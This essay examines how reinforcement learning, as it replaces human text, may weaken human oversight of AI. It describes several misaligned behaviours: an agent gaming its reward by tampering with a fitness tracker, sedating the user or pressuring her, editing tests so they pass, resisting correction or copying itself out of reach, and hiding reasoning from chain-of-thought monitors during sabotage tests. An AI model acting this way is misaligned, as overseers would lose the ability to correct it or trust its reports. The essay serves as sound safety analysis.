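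Figures for how much code AI writes can exaggerate its effect on research. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on coding and half on deciding what to try and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project that took 100 days takes 55, so she works 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double her speed. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a similar model to argue that a very large rise in code output at Anthropic is compatible with a much smaller rise in research speed. He presents this as his own view, and others at METR disagree.

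### A boost that could run out

RL may also have sped up progress only temporarily, because developers were using so little RL at first. *Improvements in ‘reasoning’ AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds* (Wiggers, 2025) describes an Epoch AI analysis that found progress from reasoning models could slow within a year.

Suppose, for example, that a developer's total training compute grows fivefold every year and RL starts at 0.5% of it. The developer raises that share to 5% in the first year and 50% in the second, then keeps it there because pretraining needs the other half. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points to the capability index.

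| Year | Share of computing used for RL | Growth in RL computing | Points gained from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% → 5% | 50-fold | 8.5 |
| 2 | 5% → 50% | 50-fold | 8.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 5-fold | 3.5 |

Each tenfold increase in RL spending helps as much in the third year as before, but that spending can now grow only as fast as her total budget. Progress will slow more sharply if RL also approaches a ceiling, as in the curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted.

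If the index rose by 15 points a year for two years and then went back to rising by 8, it would stay 14 points above the old trend. AI would remain almost two years ahead of schedule but would not pull any further ahead. Anyone who extrapolated from the first two years would mistake this temporary boost for a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

The slowdown had not appeared in Epoch AI's index by September 2026, 16 months after Wiggers's article. RL may still have had room to grow, or one of the other causes, such as spending or AI-assisted research, may have offset slower gains from RL. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use for RL, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Developers could also move on to another method that starts small, such as training agents in learned simulators, and scale it up quickly. A series of temporary boosts would look the same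 on the index as a lasting increase in the rate of progress, as long as researchers found each new method before the gains from the last one faded.

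## What changes for human oversight

To oversee an AI system, people have to tell it what they want and notice when it does something else. Pretraining on human text made both easier, although developers adopted it because it worked, not for safety. Replacing that text with self-generated data could remove some of this benefit.

### What human text gave overseers

In 2019, the most advanced AI systems included game players such as AlphaGo Zero. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalls that it was unclear how anyone could get human values into such systems, because they lacked the concepts. A game-playing agent might learn to make one group of pixels hit another, but it had no way to distinguish a killing from the capture of a knight in chess. A language model, by contrast, is trained on many accounts of injuries, insults and broken promises. If someone asks it whether a plan would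 upset a colleague, it can often answer as most people would.

Training on human text turned out to be the easiest way to build a general system, and it happened to produce systems that imitate human values and reasoning and aren't agents by default. Ord calls this a gift, and he thinks such accidents have affected safety more than deliberate attempts to steer the technology have.

But a system can know human values without being guided by them. A model may explain why it is wrong to read somebody's diary, then read the diary because its task rewards finding a date. Ord considers it an open question whether models' moral knowledge guides their actions. This knowledge still helps an overseer, who can write "don't embarrass the patient" without defining embarrassment in code.

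Human text also gave overseers reasoning they can read. Reasoning models write out their steps, called a *chain of thought*, mostly in ordinary language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as a unique opportunity, because overseers can check the steps for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The summary of a talk by OpenAI's Tomek Korbak puts it as "We got lucky" (Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*). Current models can do only a limited amount of computation without writing anything down, so they have to write out the steps of a hard task. They have also been bad at keeping information out of those steps, even when instructed to.

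### Rewards in place of examples

A language model picks up manners along with facts. If people in its training text usually apologise after a mistake, it learns to write apologies too. Steven Byrnes argues that an agent trained by RL alone would instead get everything it cares about from its reward (Byrnes, 2025, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). If such an agent watches a man stand in a queue and get an ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and it will queue if ice cream helps it earn reward. But watching him gives it no reason to respect queues.

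Silver and Sutton accept that a system that pursues a single fixed reward doesn't look like one people can steer. They propose having a neural network calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent has to do well on these measurements, while her reports of how satisfied she is adjust which ones the network uses and how it combines them. A small amount of human data could then direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

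Silver and Sutton apply the idea of an adjustable reward to a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to make them. Signs of human concern would change the system's goal long before that. Managers do something similar when they revise an employee's target after she finds a way to game it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says the approach still needs an enormous amount of research.

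Byrnes objects that adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if the agent can game every mixture. In a simple version of the proposal, the reward is

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is a measured signal and feedback sets the weights w. Suppose that honest coaching gets the user to 9,000 steps a day and 7 hours of sleep. The agent could instead strap her fitness tracker to a paint shaker, then give her a sedative at night, for a recorded 40,000 steps and 9 hours. The second plan earns more for any positive weights. Lowering the weight on steps only makes the sedative matter more. Byrnes compares the set of possible rewards to a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which it doesn't help to have a sophisticated way of choosing where to stand.

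Silver and Sutton's neural network could be more flexible than this sum, and Byrnes says he may have misread their short description. The network might learn to ignore a tracker on a paint shaker once someone had marked that as cheating. But it would still be a learned verifier, and training teaches the agent to exploit the mistakes such a verifier makes consistently. Making the user's satisfaction the only reward doesn't solve the problem either, since the agent could then get more reward by pressuring or deceiving her into reporting satisfaction.

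Developers can now correct an agent's bad behavior by trial and error. They train the agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change the reward and try again. Byrnes agrees that this works today and expects it to keep working for some time. In the discussion below his post, he even predicts that companies will soon train flagrant lying and cheating out of current models this way. He expects the method to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent could behave well while developers are watching, or copy itself somewhere they can't reach.

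An agent could also resist correction because it doesn't aim directly at reward. Many RL agents choose plans using a learned estimate of how good the results will be, and the reward only corrects that estimate afterwards. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug, even though it would feel rewarding, because she doesn't want to become someone who craves it. This is sensible in a person, but an AI system could protect a mistaken goal in the same way from the user feedback that was supposed to fix it. An agent that keeps learning will correct most of its mistaken estimates as it meets new situations, but the correction comes too late if it has already taken an action that nobody can undo.

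Rewarding only short-term results could limit the danger. An agent rewarded for how much the user exercises in the next hour would gain little by taking control of the user's life. But this would give up long-term planning, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

Neither side has tested the proposal in a capable agent. Systems do game their rewards, as when a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting points instead of racing. Byrnes claims that a much more capable agent would deceive its overseers, based on reasoning about how such an agent would plan. Feedback can only correct an agent that lets people see what it is doing and change it, so this reasoning shows a gap in the proposal, but not how likely the worst outcome is.

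### Whether reasoning stays readable

Models learn to reason in human language during pretraining, but RL rewards whatever reasoning leads to a good answer. Silver and Sutton, who doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, warn that moving away from it may make systems harder to interpret. There were early signs of this drift. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, and Korbak says that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, though it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

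Developers can make the problem worse by rewarding reasoning that looks good, because this trains the model to leave evidence of misbehavior out of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has therefore tried to reward only the results (Pachocki, 2026). If nobody grades the reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

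For a while, monitoring models by reading their reasoning seemed to work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured *monitorability*, or how well a monitor, usually a second model, can predict facts about a model's behaviour from what it is allowed to see. In some tests, the researchers gave the model a hint and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced the answer. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Over two of OpenAI's large RL runs, monitorability rose slightly at first and then changed little. The researchers warned that two runs couldn't rule out a decline at much larger scales.

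In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests under two kinds of conditions.

In the first kind, Astra did its tasks with no instruction to hide anything, and GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with the older model for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote at length, but in a few tests Astra still gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that a hint had changed. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with the older model. In two tests this was because Astra's answers acknowledged more openly what had influenced them. In another, both models had to smuggle out confidential figures,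 and Astra was worse at hiding them.

In the second kind, OpenAI told the model to control or conceal its reasoning, for example by alternating capital and small letters throughout while solving a problem. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. When Astra was told to think about anything except a history question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then answered the question correctly. A model that can control its reasoning this well might also be able to keep evidence out of it.

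OpenAI also instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in a simulated copy of the company's systems without alerting the monitors. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting past monitors that read only its reasoning. A strict monitor designed for the test, which saw everything the model wrote and did, caught nearly all of these attempts. OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes failed to give the attempts the highest priority. The tests found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

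OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. That is true of the sabotage results, but average monitorability was also lower without that instruction. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a model that reveals less of its reasoning gives monitors less to flag, this result is reassuring only to the extent that the flags can be trusted.

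It is unclear how much of the decline RL caused. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during RL, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models, and the company is still investigating why. But Pachocki attributes part of the decline to better pretraining, which lets models solve more problems without writing anything down. Better use of human text can therefore also make a model harder to monitor. Pachocki also points out that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

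The network's design is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports that part of Astra is a "looped transformer", which processes information several times internally before it produces a word. According to the article, safety experts fear that this hides reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design didn't cause the increase in control. That addresses only part of the concern, because a model could do more of its reasoning internally without getting better at controlling what it writes.

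Developers can recover some readability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI's 2025 study found that such a model can nearly match a larger one and is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run.

### Work that people can't judge

Readable reasoning matters most where people can't judge the results. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, argues that current methods for making AI systems behave well rely on human supervision, and that people won't be able to supervise systems far more capable than they are. Pachocki adds that as models pass people in more areas, it gets harder to tell how capable the models are.

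This problem can arise with any training data, but self-generated data could bring it on sooner. Silver and Sutton want agents to find strategies whose merit a human rater would miss. Suppose a health assistant proposes a strange medication schedule that works. An expert who vetoes everything she doesn't understand would block it, but she would also block a schedule that improves the measurements while slowly damaging the liver. Byrnes notes that other DeepMind researchers, working on a technique called MONA, want to prevent effective strategies that people can't understand.

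Self-generated data works best in the areas where people need to understand least. When a proof is written in Lean, the software checks each step, so a person only has to confirm that the theorem is the one she meant. If the same argument were written as an essay, an expert would have to read every line. Tests do a similar job for software, but less reliably. A program can pass its tests and still contain a security flaw, and a model that can edit the tests may change them so that they always pass. An overseer therefore gains most from a checker that the model can't alter and that covers everything she cares about, but few medical treatments have such a checker.

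### What the evidence says about systems trained from scratch

Almost every system that allows these checks still starts from human text, and Byrnes regards that as a real protection. If a current language model seems kind, he takes this as some evidence that it isn't secretly indifferent to people, because it mostly inherits its behaviour from human writing. He warns about systems that get all or nearly all of their behaviour from RL.

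The protection may weaken as RL increases. Pachocki describes models whose thoughts are well-meaning at first but which, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to distort those thoughts to justify whatever reaches the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. OpenAI's agents showed a different weakness when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. They followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that their training should have taught them to respect.

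None of this measures what a capable system trained from scratch would do, because nobody has built one. AlphaGo Zero and Minimo don't reason in words or deal with people, so researchers can't test them for honesty. DORA comes closest to providing evidence. It taught itself to play Diplomacy in a way that didn't fit with how human-like players play, so it coordinated poorly with them, but this isn't a sign of hostility.

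Some conclusions about such a system are still fairly safe. If it had never seen human language, it wouldn't reason in English, so overseers would need another way to follow its thinking. It would also have no store of human moral judgements unless its environment supplied them. Whether it would be indifferent to people is much less certain, because that depends on a reward function that nobody has written yet. Byrnes thinks some reward function could probably produce a system that is both highly capable and compassionate, but he says nobody knows what it is.

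Researchers could now take one pretrained model, give copies of it increasing amounts of RL, and test at each stage how well its reasoning predicts its actions and whether it still follows human norms when breaking them would earn more reward. OpenAI has tracked how well reasoning predicts actions over two training runs. Tracking norm-following in the same way would show how quickly RL weakens the habits a model learns from human text.
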